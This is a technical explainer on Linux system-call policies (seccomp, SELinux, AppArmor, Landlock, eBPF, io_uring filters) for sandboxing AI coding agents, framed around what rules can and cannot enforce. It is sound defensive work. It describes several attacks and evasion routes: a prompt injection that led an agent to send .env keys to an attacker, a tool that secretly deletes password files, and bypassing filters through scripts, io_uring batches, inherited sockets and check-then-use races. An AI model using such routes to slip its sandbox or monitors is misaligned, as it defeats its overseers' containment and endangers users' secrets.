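# System-call policies for AI agents: what seccomp, SELinux, AppArmor, Landlock and eBPF rules can and cannot guarantee

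## How an agent's commands reach the kernel, and where the rules are checked

A coding agent is a language model joined to a program that carries out the actions the model outputs, such as reading a file or running a command, and returns each result so the model can choose the next step. Because those commands can delete files or send data anywhere the user could, people often run them in an agent sandbox, an environment that limits what the commands can reach. On Linux, the limits are largely rules about system calls, which are requests from a program to the core of the operating system, for instance to open a file or connect to another machine.

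A user who sandboxes an agent wants passwords to stay private, the released version of the software to stay intact, and the agent to do only its job. Linux has no concept of a released version or a job, so a sandbox can enforce every rule in its configuration and still allow what its owner installed it to prevent.

### The pull-request task

In an ordinary job, a user asks such an agent to fix a failing test in a software project and open a pull request (a proposal, on a hosting site such as GitHub, that the maintainers accept a change). The project is stored in a repository, a directory whose history the program Git records as a series of commits. Developers work on side branches, and the branch named main holds the version that everyone else relies on.

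The user has at least five expectations here, most of them unspoken.

- *Workspace*: the agent writes only inside the repository. Suppose Git refuses to commit without an author's name and the agent supplies one with `git config --global`. That command writes to a settings file in the user's home directory, and the property fails.
- *Secret*: the contents of `.env`, the file where many projects keep passwords and access keys, never leave the machine. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, recounts a real case in which instructions hidden in a code file led Anthropic's Claude Code to read keys from `.env` and send them to an attacker.
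- *Test*: the tests pass after the last edit and before the commit. An agent that runs the tests, tidies one more line and commits has broken this, even if the line was harmless.
- *Branch*: the agent pushes nothing to main. With common settings, a bare `git push` from a copy of the project that is still on main is enough to violate it.
- *Request*: the agent does nothing that the user did not ask for. Say the test passes with a newer version of one library, and the agent upgrades every library in the project.

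*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) split the agent instruction files of 64 popular repositories into 2,116 statements and found that 64% required, forbade or set conditions on an action. Examples include "Never push to main directly", "Run the full test suite before committing" and "Data read from .env must not reach the network". Of these policies, 83% concerned file contents, commands or connections, and the other 17% concerned only reasoning or style. But the 83% overstates how much the operating system can check, because nearly three quarters of those policies made sense only to someone who knew the project or the current request, such as which command runs the full test suite or whether the user has approved an upgrade.

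### Processes, system calls and files

A running program is a process with its own memory, and the processor stops it from touching the hardware or the memory of other processes. To do anything beyond computing on its own data, it needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the disks, the network and the other processes. To make a system call, the process puts the number of the service it wants and up to six arguments into the processor's registers, then hands control to the kernel, which performs the service or returns an error. *Where Do LSMs Fit?*, a primer from the project behind the Linux security module AppArmor, counts more than 450 system calls, of which most programs use a small fraction. Nearly everything a program does to the outside world goes through system calls. One of the rare exceptions is using memory it already shares with another process.

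Some system-call arguments are plain numbers, and others are pointers, which are addresses in the process's own memory where longer data, such as a file name, is stored.

A program names a file by its path, for example `/home/dev/app/.env`. The kernel follows the path directory by directory to the file's inode, a record of its owner, its permissions and the location of its contents on disk. One inode can have several paths. If the kernel allows the program to open the file, it returns a file descriptor, a small number that later read and write calls use instead of a path.

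The kernel checks ordinary Unix read and write permissions when a process opens a file and does not repeat the check on later reads and writes. Landlock, which lets a process restrict itself, works the same way, according to the kernel's guide, *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026). A process can also pass an open descriptor, and the access it carries, to another process. If a process opens `.env` before a Landlock rule is applied, the rule does not restrict reads or writes through that descriptor.

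A process creates another by copying itself with the `clone` system call, and the copy usually loads a different program with `execve`. The child starts with its parent's user identity and inherits any seccomp filter or Landlock restriction that applies to the parent.

### Owner-set permissions, mandatory rules and the reference monitor

Every file on Linux has an owner, who decides which users may read, write or execute it. The kernel checks these permissions against the user a process runs as, regardless of the program, so two programs that the same user starts have identical access. A coding agent that a developer starts under their own account can therefore read their private keys and every other project on the disk, because the developer can. The administrator account, root, bypasses most of these checks.

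Mandatory access control adds rules, set by system policy, that a file's owner cannot override. According to AppArmor, mandatory policies confine programs as well as users, and a compromised program cannot loosen its own confinement. Such a policy can let the developer's editor open `.env` but block the agent, even though both run under the same account. Somebody has to write the policy and keep it up to date, and a loose policy protects very little.

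Both schemes need something that does the checking, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) gives the classic specification for it. Anderson wanted to let US Air Force users with different clearances share one computer, assuming that some of them were hostile and could write their own programs. The study proposed a reference monitor, which compares every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices with a list of authorised references. The list can be pictured as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely.

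The third requirement was already a problem in 1972, when Anderson criticized GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the day, for having 200,000 or 300,000 instructions. Linux is far larger, at tens of millions of lines of source code, though much of that is for particular devices. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies the design to agents, treating the model as untrusted and counting the host operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the monitor among the parts that have to work. Even a correct policy therefore depends on a correct kernel. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) recounts how capable models have recently made it less safe to assume that the kernel is correct.

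### One `git push`, from the model to the network

Suppose the agent has fixed the test, committed the change on a side branch, `fix-test`, and now has to push the branch to the hosting site. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that general-purpose agents run, and a coding agent's loop is much the same. The model returns structured text. The agent's runtime (the program around the model) parses it to find the requested tool and its arguments, calls the tool, and appends the output to the conversation. Here the tool is a shell and the argument is the string `git push origin fix-test`, so the push exists only as text until the shell runs it.

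Then the runtime starts a shell, and the kernel gets involved. Over an SSH connection, the main system calls look roughly like this, with the arguments simplified and most calls left out:

```
execve("/bin/sh", ["sh", "-c", "git push origin fix-test"])
execve("/usr/bin/git", ["git", "push", "origin", "fix-test"])
openat(".git/config", read-only) = 3
read(3, ...)
execve("/usr/bin/ssh", ["ssh", "git@github.com", "git-receive-pack 'team/app.git'"])
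connect(3, address of github.com, port 22)
openat("/home/dev/.ssh/id_ed25519", read-only) = 4
execve(".git/hooks/pre-push", ...)
write(3, encrypted data)
```

The shell finds Git and runs it. Git opens the repository's configuration to find the address of `origin`, then starts `ssh` as a child process to connect to the server. Each process has its own descriptor numbers, so 3 refers to the configuration file in Git and the network connection in `ssh`. The `ssh` process reads the developer's private key to log in. If the repository has a script named `pre-push`, Git runs it with the same access Git has before sending anything. Other child processes pack the commits, and `ssh` sends the data over the connection.

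The branch name appears only in the first two lines. The `ssh` process receives the repository name, the `connect` call receives an address and a port, and the `write` call receives ciphertext. A push to main would produce the same list except for the branch name. If the agent had typed a bare `git push`, the branch name would not appear at all, because Git would have looked up the current branch in a file.

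### Checking the tool call and checking the system calls

A guard can inspect the tool call before the runtime executes it, or it can inspect system calls in the kernel. Many agent guards inspect the tool call because it is readable. For example, a pattern that refuses any command containing `git push origin main` takes a minute to write.

The agent could also write that command into a file, `release.sh`, and some steps later ask for `sh release.sh`. The second tool call contains no push. Zheng and colleagues give the same example with a `git commit` inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. This can happen without bad intent, since a build tool or an installer may also run Git. In the kernel, the indirect push looks like the direct one because Git still has to start and connect. ActPlane, the system that Zheng and colleagues built, places its checks in the kernel and applies them to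 the agent's whole process tree. They acknowledge that a rule that looks for the program `git` misses a custom client that speaks Git's protocol, although that client's connections and writes remain visible.

The pull-request task has this problem because running a project's tests means running whatever code they contain. Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, combined 85 harmful goals with ordinary bug-fixing tasks and delivered each goal in four ways: as an instruction slipped into the prompt, inside a tool the agent might call, in a script already on the machine, and in the repository's own tests. This produced 340 attacks. In one, a tool named `validate_patch` checks a patch as advertised but also deletes the system's file of group passwords. The transcript shows a sensible call and a sensible answer, and two defences that judge the transcript allowed the call. Another defence avoided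 the damage only because it had refused 31 of 39 harmless calls, so the agent never reached the malicious one.

Without a defence, 338 of the 340 attacks succeeded. AgentBouncer, which intercepts system calls and network requests and decides on them before they take effect, cut that to 36, and the agent solved about as many tasks as before (72.94% against 71.47% when there was no attack). This is good evidence that where the check happens matters, but weaker evidence for fixed rules in the kernel. AgentBouncer refers calls that its preset rules do not cover to a second language model, which also reads the user's task and the tool call, so its advantage comes from this context as well as from where it checks.

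The same experiment shows why the check has to happen before the operation runs. AgentSentinel, an earlier defence, records events and kills the offending process afterwards. It correctly flagged the deletion in the `validate_patch` case, but only after the file was gone.

A check in the kernel can't take into account what the command was meant to do. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) contrasts system calls, which have a fixed format and specified effects, with tool calls, whose meaning a model infers from ordinary language. An agent may read "clean up old records" as permission to delete everything, and the resulting system calls are the same whether or not the user meant that. A smaller problem is that the agent usually receives only an error code when the kernel refuses a call. Zheng and colleagues complain that this code doesn't identify the policy the agent broke or explain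 how to comply.

### Five mechanisms compared

Linux can check rules at several points. Seccomp checks them as a system call enters the kernel, using a filter, which is a small program attached to a process that allows or refuses each call based on its number and raw argument values.

Most of the others act further in, at Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks, which are points inside the kernel where it consults a security policy just before accessing an object. Smalley, Fraser and Vance trace them in *Linux Security Modules* to March 2001, when the US National Security Agency presented SELinux, its own set of kernel changes, to the kernel's developers. Several rival projects had separate patches, and Linus Torvalds asked for one general framework that any of them could use. The framework entered the main kernel in December 2003. Besides the hooks, it added a field to the kernel's records of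 processes, inodes, open files and sockets where a security module can keep its own data. Hooks also mean that a policy writer doesn't have to list every way of doing one thing. For example, a program can open a file with `open`, `openat`, `openat2` or `creat`, and the same `file_open` hook runs each time.

| Mechanism | Where the kernel consults it | What its rules can refer to | Who may install it |
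|---|---|---|---|
| Seccomp | On entry to each system call | The call's number and raw argument values | Any process, for itself and its future children, once it gives up the ability to gain privileges |
| SELinux | At LSM hooks | Labels (security tags) on processes, files and sockets, and the type of access | The system's administrator |
| AppArmor | At LSM hooks | The profile of the running program, and the paths of files | The system's administrator |
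| Landlock | At LSM hooks | Directories and what lies beneath them, TCP and UDP port numbers, and some kernel privileges | Any process, for itself and its future children, on the same condition as for seccomp |
| eBPF programs on LSM hooks | At the hooks the programs attach to | The kernel data that the hook supplies, and anything the programs have stored from earlier events | Privileged users, for the whole system |

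eBPF is a way to load small programs into the running kernel, which first verifies that they are safe to run. The Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* presents their use on hooks as a means of writing system-wide mandatory policy, and ActPlane builds on eBPF.

In practice, much depends on who can install the rules. An agent's runtime without administrator rights can still apply a seccomp filter and a Landlock ruleset to itself before it starts the first shell, and every later command inherits both. A process can add Landlock restrictions later but cannot remove them. SELinux and AppArmor policies need someone with authority over the machine. A system ordinarily cannot run SELinux and AppArmor together, because both are "major" modules and a system runs at most one of those, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Linux Security Module Usage*. Landlock and eBPF programs stack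 on top of whichever one is present.

The mechanisms are meant to be used together. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that system-call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and leaves control of information flow to other tools, possibly a security module. When several mechanisms are active, an operation goes ahead only if all of them and the ordinary file permissions allow it. Adding a layer can therefore reduce the agent's access but cannot restore access that another layer has refused.

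## Which properties a monitor of system calls can enforce

Seccomp, SELinux, AppArmor, Landlock and eBPF all check operations while a program runs and can refuse one before it goes ahead. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out what any such mechanism can enforce, whatever language its rules use.

The result covers monitors that observe a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to violate a policy. Reference monitors, firewalls and most other operating system protections belong to this class. Such a monitor can use only the steps taken so far, with no information about what the program will do next or what it would have done with different input. The result does not apply to a compiler that analyses source code, because the compiler has some of that information.

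### Safety properties

Schneider derived three requirements for any policy that such a monitor can enforce. First, whether a run (one execution of the program) violates the policy must depend on that run alone, because the monitor observes only one run. Second, a violation must be identifiable after a finite number of steps, since otherwise the monitor can never act on it. Third, once a partial run has violated the policy, no later steps may make the run comply. The program could halt at any moment, so if the monitor allows a violation that later steps might correct, the run may end before they happen.

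Policies that meet these requirements are safety properties, a term from program verification for requirements that some "bad thing" never happens. Formally, a set Γ of acceptable runs is a safety property if, for every run σ outside Γ,

$$\exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma$$

where σ[..i] is the first *i* steps of the run and τ is any continuation. Every unacceptable run, in other words, has a point after which nothing can save it.

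The workspace property from the pull-request task fits this definition, with a write outside the repository as the bad thing. The test property fits too, although it concerns the order of events. Schneider specifies such policies with security automata. An automaton has a set of states and moves between them as events occur, and the monitor stops the program if the automaton has no move for the next event. For the test property, two states are enough:

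| Current state | Agent edits a file | Tests run and pass | Agent tries to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested (start) | Untested | Tested | Stop the agent |
| Tested | Untested | Tested | Allow |

The monitor only has to track which of the two states it is in. Recognising the events is harder, because somebody has to identify the command that runs the tests and every way of making a commit.

The user's main wish, that the agent eventually open a pull request, isn't a safety property. However long the agent has run without opening one, it could still do so at the next step, so the monitor should never stop it for failing to open one. Stopping it would guarantee that it never does. Schneider makes the same point about a seller who has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can block everything the seller does except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver it.

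A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties, because it can't prevent the violation. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for this file" is a safety property, but time keeps passing after the monitor terminates a program. If the limit is 60 steps of the program instead, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before the sixty-first. A deadline for the pull request is unenforceable for the same reason as the 60-second limit.

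### Monitors that hold events back

Linux usually refuses a forbidden call with an error and lets the program continue. According to Schneider, a monitor that can either do this or terminate the program can't enforce any more policies than one that can only terminate it. A monitor can enforce more policies if it can also suppress an event and insert it later.

Suppose the user requires that every batch of edits end with passing tests. A monitor that can only stop the agent can't enforce this, because the first edit comes before the tests that check it. But a sandbox could keep the edits in a temporary copy of the repository and apply them to the real one only after the tests pass. If the agent gives up halfway, the real repository is unchanged.

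This works as long as nothing outside the sandbox has to respond to the events while the monitor holds them back. A monitor could not hold back a whole `git push`, for example, because `ssh` has to exchange messages with the server to log in before Git can send anything. Being able to change events also doesn't give the monitor any more information about them.

### Why a leak depends on more than one run

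The secret property is different because it depends on more than one run of the program. Suppose `.env` gives a database port as 5432, which is also the usual default for PostgreSQL, a common database program. The project's tests send a status report containing the number 5432 to an outside server. The test program may have copied the number from `.env`, or the number may be written into the program itself. The same bytes leave the machine either way. Whether `.env` influenced them depends on what the program would have sent in another run, with 6000 in the file instead.

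Schneider concluded from this kind of case that no monitor of the class can enforce exactly the absence of information flow, meaning movement of data from one place to another, directly or through intermediaries. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a theory that covers such policies. An ordinary property is a set of runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, each containing all the runs that some acceptable system could produce, so it can require that a system with one run also have another.

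"The secret has no influence on the output" takes this form. The classic version, noninterference, divides a system's events into secret and public ones. In Clarkson and Schneider's formulation, a deterministic system with the set of runs *T* satisfies noninterference if

$$\forall t \in T\ \exists t' \in T:\ \mathrm{secretInputs}(t') = \varepsilon\ \wedge\ \mathrm{public}(t') = \mathrm{public}(t)$$

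where ε is the empty sequence. For each run there must be another with no secret inputs at all, in which someone who observes only the public events observes exactly the same thing.

One of their examples shows how these policies differ from safety properties. A program unpredictably chooses to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the program satisfies the policy that possible outputs must not depend on secrets. If we keep only the runs in which it chose to output the secret bit, the program reveals the secret every time, even though all those runs were possible before. Removing runs can never break a safety property, but it can break a hyperproperty, so a monitor that stops runs may even create a leak if its decision to stop depends on the secret.

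For some hyperproperties, a finite number of partial runs is enough to prove a violation. One is observational determinism, which requires runs that start out looking alike to a public observer to keep looking alike. Two runs that start alike and then diverge violate it, so a tester can run a program twice, changing only the contents of `.env`, and compare the outputs. Clarkson and Schneider prove more generally that if *k* runs always suffice to show a violation, the policy is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of *k* copies of the system running side by side. Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) surveys the specification languages developed since then and the algorithms for checking and monitoring hyperproperties.

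Comparing two copies of a coding agent is awkward because both would act on real servers. A language model may well choose different commands in two runs even when `.env` is the same, so a difference in output wouldn't show that the secret in `.env` caused it. A kernel monitor normally watches only one copy of a live agent.

The monitor can instead enforce a stricter safety property that implies the property the user wants. Schneider's first example of a security automaton forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. For the pull-request task, the rule could be that after any of the agent's processes opens `.env`, none of them may use the network. This protects the secret if the rule covers every way of reading the file and every way of sending data, and Schneider warns that some of these may be hard to find. The rule also blocks a lot of harmless work. Many test suites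 load `.env` just to find a local database, and after running one, the agent could no longer push its fix.

### Two pushes with the same event trace

The branch property, "nothing is pushed to main", is a safety property, and one run is enough to violate it. That makes it look simpler than the secret property, but the monitor may not be able to observe a push to main.

Suppose two runs, A and B, have the same event trace, which is the sequence of events that a given monitor can observe, but only A violates the property. At each event, the monitor has the same information in both runs, even if it records every earlier event, so a deterministic rule gives the same decision. The rule therefore either allows both runs, including the violation, or refuses both, including the run that satisfies the property. Deciding at random doesn't help, because the probability of refusal is the same in both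 runs.

The traces only have to match up to the last moment when stopping A would prevent the harm.

Suppose a monitor records which programs start and which network addresses they connect to. An agent makes the same commit in two runs, on main in run A and on the side branch `fix-test` in run B. It then runs a bare `git push`, which with common settings pushes the current branch. In both runs the monitor records a shell, Git, `ssh` and a connection to GitHub. It doesn't record the branch name, which is sent only inside the encrypted connection.

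A monitor that observes more can tell some of these runs apart:

| What the monitor records | `git push origin main` and `git push origin fix-test` | Bare `git push` from main and from `fix-test` |
|---|---|---|
| Programs and network addresses | Same trace | Same trace |
| The above, and each program's arguments | Different | Same trace |
| The above, and the contents of Git's settings and its record of the current branch | Different | Different |
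| The branch names that Git is about to send, before encryption | Different | Different |

Recording the contents of Git's files helps only if the rule also reproduces Git's logic for choosing a destination. The names of the files are of limited use because Git updates its local record of the server's branch only after the server has accepted the push.

The last row describes the most direct check. Git passes the destination branches to the repository's `pre-push` script, which can cancel the push before Git sends any commits. But the script is a file in the repository, where the agent is meant to have write access, so it fails Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof unless the sandbox protects it separately. The hosting service also receives the branch name and can refuse the push.

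Observing more inside the kernel would not help a monitor enforce the request property, because an upgrade the user asked for and one nobody asked for can produce identical system calls.

Refusing both pushes is sound because no push to main gets through. However, Schneider notes that a stricter substitute policy may prohibit runs that the original allows, and in the extreme case it permits no runs at all. Here the agent can edit, test and commit, but the user has to push the branch by hand before anyone can open a pull request.

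Control engineers met the same problem when they designed supervisors for systems whose events they could only partly observe. A supervisor issues the same control action after any two sequences of events that look the same to it (Lima, 2002, *Discrete Event Dynamic Systems*, lecture slides). *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2013) calls such sequences lookalikes. The standard condition, observability, roughly requires that if a specification permits an event after one sequence, it also permits that event after every permitted lookalike where the event could occur. If a specification fails this condition, no supervisor can enforce it exactly.

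The designer then has to settle for a narrower policy, and Cai and colleagues point out that there is generally no single best one. The two pushes show why. Suppose the agent starts on a side branch and only ever runs a bare `git push`. The monitor can't observe which branch the agent is on, but the designer can decide in advance whether switching to main will work. One safe policy lets the agent switch freely and refuses every push, while another prevents switching and allows every push. No safe supervisor can permit everything that either policy permits, because it would have to allow a push before the switch and refuse the same push afterwards, and it can't observe the switch.

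Cai and colleagues propose a stricter condition that always gives a single largest solution. It compares lookalikes within a fixed reference set of runs, rather than only among the runs that the candidate rule permits. If the reference set here contains every acceptable run, the solution is to let the agent switch branches and refuse all pushes. That is the wrong choice for someone who wants a pull request. (In real Git, an agent on a side branch can also name main as the destination, so disabling the switch would not be enough.)

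### How much of what projects ask for is checkable

Zheng and colleagues' survey of agent instruction files, published in June 2026, gives some idea of how common these difficulties are. They collected the files from 64 repositories on 23 May 2026, favouring AI-agent projects and leaving out inactive ones. Half of the repositories had about 20,000 GitHub stars or more. Of the 2,116 statements in the files, 1,361 were policies, which the researchers sorted by what a checker would need to examine.

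| What a check needs | Share of the 1,361 policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, communication or style, with no trace in the system | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| The contents of a file | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| One command, file access or connection | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
| Several events, in order or linked by data | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

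Tools that inspect source code are better at checking policies about file contents, and Zheng and colleagues leave those policies to them. Kernel hooks could in principle enforce the 607 policies in the two groups about events, which are the policies ActPlane is built for. Policies that depend on several events form the smallest group, but 81% of the repositories had at least one.

Of the 1,127 policies that leave some trace in the system, 26.4% were self-contained, with every command and path spelled out. 64.2% depended on the project, and 9.4% on the current task or on permission the user might have given. Policies about several events needed this context most often, in 95% of cases.

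The self-contained share is even lower for policies about events. Of the roughly 300 self-contained policies, about 220 concerned file contents, a category in which 42% were self-contained. That leaves about 80 of the 607 policies about events that someone could turn into a fixed rule without reading the repository or knowing the task.

A pipeline using language models extracted the statements in two passes and labelled them. A script checked that the extracted text matched the files, and separate Claude and Codex agents cross-checked the result. Human annotators then reviewed a sample of 100 statements, under 5% of the total, and found the labels correct. Zheng and colleagues report no measure of how often independent annotators agreed. I expect the distinction between one event and several to be the least reliable, since it often depends on how a project works. The selection also favours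 popular projects whose maintainers write instructions for agents, and it gives little evidence about wishes that users never write down.

A more basic limit is that the survey's labels don't show whether a rule can enforce a policy exactly. The survey files "Never push to main directly" under one event and counts it as self-contained, because a single push breaks it. But a given monitor may be unable to distinguish that push from one the project allows. The survey files "Data read from .env must not reach the network" under several events, which is right for a rule that tracks which processes have read the file. Such a rule is a stricter substitute for the requirement that the secret have no influence on what is sent. The 607 policies are therefore those for which someone can write a relevant rule, and rules can enforce only some of them exactly.

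## What seccomp filters can check, and why they cannot read memory

Seccomp runs before the kernel has looked up any file or connection, so its rules can check only the values the calling program has put in the processor's registers. The first version of seccomp, meant for programs that only compute on untrusted data, allowed a process to do little more than read and write through descriptors it already had open. Filters, which let a process choose its own restrictions, were added in Linux 3.5 in July 2012 (Kerrisk, 2023, *System Programming for Linux Containers*).

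### What a filter receives and returns

Each time a filtered process makes a system call, the kernel fills in a 64-byte record and runs the filter on it. For the `connect` call that `ssh` makes during the agent's push to GitHub, the record looks like this:

| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Which system call | 42 (`connect`) |
| Architecture | Which numbering convention the program used | x86-64 |
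| Instruction pointer | Where in the program the call came from | 0x7f3c21d0e5a7 |
| Six arguments | The raw contents of six registers | 3, 0x7ffc5a1e0c40, 16, and three leftover values |

The 3 is the socket's descriptor, and the 16 is the length in bytes of the address to connect to. The long number between them is the location in `ssh`'s memory where that address is stored. The filter receives this number but cannot read what is stored there, so a connection to GitHub and one to an attacker's server can produce the same record.

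The filter itself is a program in classic BPF, a very small language. It can load a number from the record, do arithmetic on it, compare it with a constant, jump forward and return a verdict. There are no backward jumps, so every filter finishes. The Linux kernel documentation lists eight verdicts, given here from the highest precedence to the lowest:

| Verdict | Effect |
|---|---|
| Kill process | The kernel ends the whole process |
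| Kill thread | The kernel ends only the thread that made the call |
| Trap | The kernel sends the thread a signal, which the program can handle |
| Error | The call fails with an error number that the filter chose |
| User notification | The kernel pauses the thread and asks another process what to do |
| Trace | The kernel asks an attached tracing program, or fails the call if there is none |
| Log | The kernel records the call and runs it |
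| Allow | The kernel runs the call |

A process can add filters but can't remove any. When several apply, the kernel runs all of them and follows the verdict with the highest precedence. If the agent's runtime installs a filter that makes `socket` return an error, and a later program adds one that allows everything, `socket` still fails.

Inherited filters stay in force when a child process loads a different program, so an unprivileged process has to give up the ability to gain privileges before it installs one. Otherwise an ordinary user could put a filter on a program that runs as root and make one of its calls fail. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003), a paper on building a sandbox at Stanford, reports that several common FreeBSD services ask the kernel to lower their privileges without checking whether it did. If a sandbox refuses the request, they carry on with full privileges.

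A seccomp filter keeps no state between calls, so it can't implement the two-state automaton for the test property. The agent's runtime can partly make up for this because it starts each command as a new process and can choose a different filter each time. For example, it might allow network access while installing libraries and block it while running the tests. But if one script does both, the whole script runs under the same filter unless a program in it applies a stricter one to itself.

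### A filter that permits only local sockets

Coding agents commonly use seccomp to cut their commands off from the network. For example, Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that OpenAI's Codex on Linux combined Landlock rules for files with a seccomp filter that blocked outgoing connections by default. A later version of its *linux sandbox* component keeps the seccomp filter but restricts files with bubblewrap, which gives a process its own view of the file tree.

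A program that wants to communicate first asks the kernel for a socket, and the first argument of that call is a plain number for the address family: 1 for local sockets (`AF_UNIX`), which connect processes on the same machine, 2 and 10 for the two versions of the internet protocol. The rule "local sockets only" is therefore within reach of a filter. Here is a simplified one for 64-bit x86 processors, with the offsets into the record in square brackets:

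```
        ld  [4]                  ; architecture
        jne #X86_64, kill
        ld  [0]                  ; system-call number
        jge #0x40000000, refuse  ; calls in the x32 convention
        jeq #425, refuse         ; io_uring_setup
        jeq #41, family          ; socket
        jeq #53, family          ; socketpair
        jmp allow
family: ld  [16]                 ; first argument
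        jeq #1, allow            ; AF_UNIX
refuse: ret ERRNO(EPERM)
kill:   ret KILL_PROCESS
allow:  ret ALLOW
```

The architecture check comes first because the same processor accepts calls in the older 32-bit convention, where 41 means `dup`, a call that copies a descriptor. A filter that checked only the number would apply its rule to the wrong call. The kernel documentation calls this the biggest pitfall in using seccomp. The x32 convention needs its own check because its calls have the same architecture value as ordinary 64-bit calls but use numbers from 0x40000000 upwards. The 32-bit convention also has a call named `socketcall`, which keeps the address family in memory, so this rule could not be written for it.

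Codex's developers allowed local sockets so that build tools could run in the sandbox. According to their notes on a change to *linux sandbox* (2025), an earlier version had blocked these sockets by mistake, and the fix let `cargo clippy`, a checker for Rust code, run there. Such tools start helper processes and communicate with them over local sockets.

The filter guarantees only that no process under it can create an internet socket, which is not enough to stop data from leaving the machine. A command may inherit a socket or an io_uring queue that its parent opened earlier, and the Codex developers left themselves a reminder in the same notes to check for this. A process can also receive an open socket from another process over a local connection, which Garfinkel lists among the indirect routes that sandbox builders overlook. When Codex later allowed `sendmsg` and `recvmsg`, which can carry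 descriptors, the developer Michael Bolin argued in *linux sandbox* that the sensible defence was to keep dangerous descriptors away from the process rather than forbid the calls that use them.

A sandboxed program can also use local sockets to reach programs outside the sandbox. The Docker service, for example, takes instructions over a local socket and has full network access. The filter can't allow the build tool's socket and refuse Docker's, because the socket's name is again stored in memory. From Linux 7.1 on, Landlock can make that distinction with a rule for local sockets, which Sakkinen uses in a sandbox called Landstrip.

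The filter also applies only to the agent's commands, not to the runtime that starts them. If the agent runs `cat .env`, the runtime adds the output to the conversation and sends it to the company that hosts the model, without the filter checking the system calls that send it.

### Arguments that arrive as pointers

The socket rule works because the address family is a number, but most of what a user would want to write rules about is passed as a pointer, which a filter can't follow. Examples are the path in `openat`, the destination in `connect`, and all three arguments of `execve` (the program's path, its arguments and its environment). A filter can refuse every new program or none, so it can't separate `git status` from `git push origin main`.

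Some newer system calls are harder to filter because they take their options in memory, which seccomp filters cannot read. The older `clone` call takes its options as a number in a register, so a filter can refuse particular options. Its successor `clone3` takes a pointer to a structure that holds them, as does `openat2`, which opens files. Designers like this form because they can add fields later without creating a new call, but a filter can only accept or refuse such a call as a whole. In a talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, a yearly meeting of kernel developers, Sarai (2024) said that many seccomp profiles block `openat2`. System software therefore can't rely on its option for confining a path lookup to one directory, which is itself a security feature.

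For the pull-request task, this leaves little that a filter can express.

| Property | Nearest seccomp rule | What the rule costs |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Refuse all calls that create, change or rename files | The agent can't edit the repository |
| Secret | Refuse internet sockets | The agent can't push or download libraries, and the runtime can still send what it has read |
| Test | None, because it depends on earlier events | |
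| Branch | Refuse internet sockets | The agent can't push to `fix-test` either |
| Request | None | |

The kernel documentation warns that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and gives its purpose as "minimizing the exposed kernel surface". A program that can make only 100 of the 450 system calls can reach fewer of the kernel's bugs, which makes the machine's other security rules harder to bypass. The documentation adds that expressive filters could be mistaken for a more complete sandbox than they are.

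### Requests that bypass the filter through io_uring

The example filter refuses `io_uring_setup` for a different reason. io_uring lets programs that do a lot of reading and writing avoid the delay of entering the kernel for each operation. The program writes requests, such as opening a file or connecting to an address, into a queue in memory that it shares with the kernel, and one `io_uring_enter` call submits a whole batch. In one mode, a kernel thread polls the queue, so the program can submit requests without making a system call.

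Seccomp runs once per system call, so for a batch of fifty io_uring requests it runs at most once, on a record that contains the queue's descriptor and the number fifty. A request in that batch to create an internet socket would go through even if the filter blocked the same request made by a direct `socket` call. Axboe (2026), who wrote io_uring, agreed in *Per-task io_uring opcode restrictions* with users who complained that seccomp and io_uring don't work together, and pointed out that a tool such as Docker can do little except disable io_uring entirely. Docker's default filter does that (raesene, 2025, *am i still contained*).

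Linux now offers an alternative. In February 2026, Axboe's *[GIT PULL] io_uring cBPF filter support* submitted filters that run on each request in the queue, and Leemhuis recorded that they had entered Linux 7.0. They use the same classic BPF as seccomp, child processes inherit them, and later filters can only add restrictions. But they run after the kernel has copied the request's data out of the program's memory, so they can safely check data that the program passed by pointer. For example, when a program makes an `openat2` request through io_uring, a filter can read its options structure, which seccomp filters cannot do.

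The kernel's developers still choose how much a filter can read for each operation. According to the liburing manual's *io_uring_register_bpf_filter(3)*, io_uring filters receive the family, type and protocol of a new socket, and the flags and mode for opening a file, but not the file's path or the address in a connection request. A sandbox could use these filters to apply the local-sockets rule to io_uring as well. It would have to install them before any command creates a queue, because they don't affect existing queues.

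### The race between the check and the use

Even if the filter could follow the pointer and read the path, another thread in the program could change the path after the check, because threads run at the same time and share all their memory. Suppose a monitor outside the kernel should let the agent's test program open anything in the repository except `.env`. The monitor reads an allowed path from the program's memory and approves it, but another thread can change the path to `.env` before the kernel reads it to carry out the call.

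| Time | Thread 1 | Thread 2 | Monitor and kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks to open the file named at address P, which contains `notes.txt` | | The kernel pauses thread 1 |
| 2 | Waiting | | The monitor reads P, finds `notes.txt` and approves |
| 3 | Waiting | Writes `.env` at P | |
| 4 | Waiting | | The kernel reads P and opens `.env` |
| 5 | Receives a descriptor for `.env` | | |

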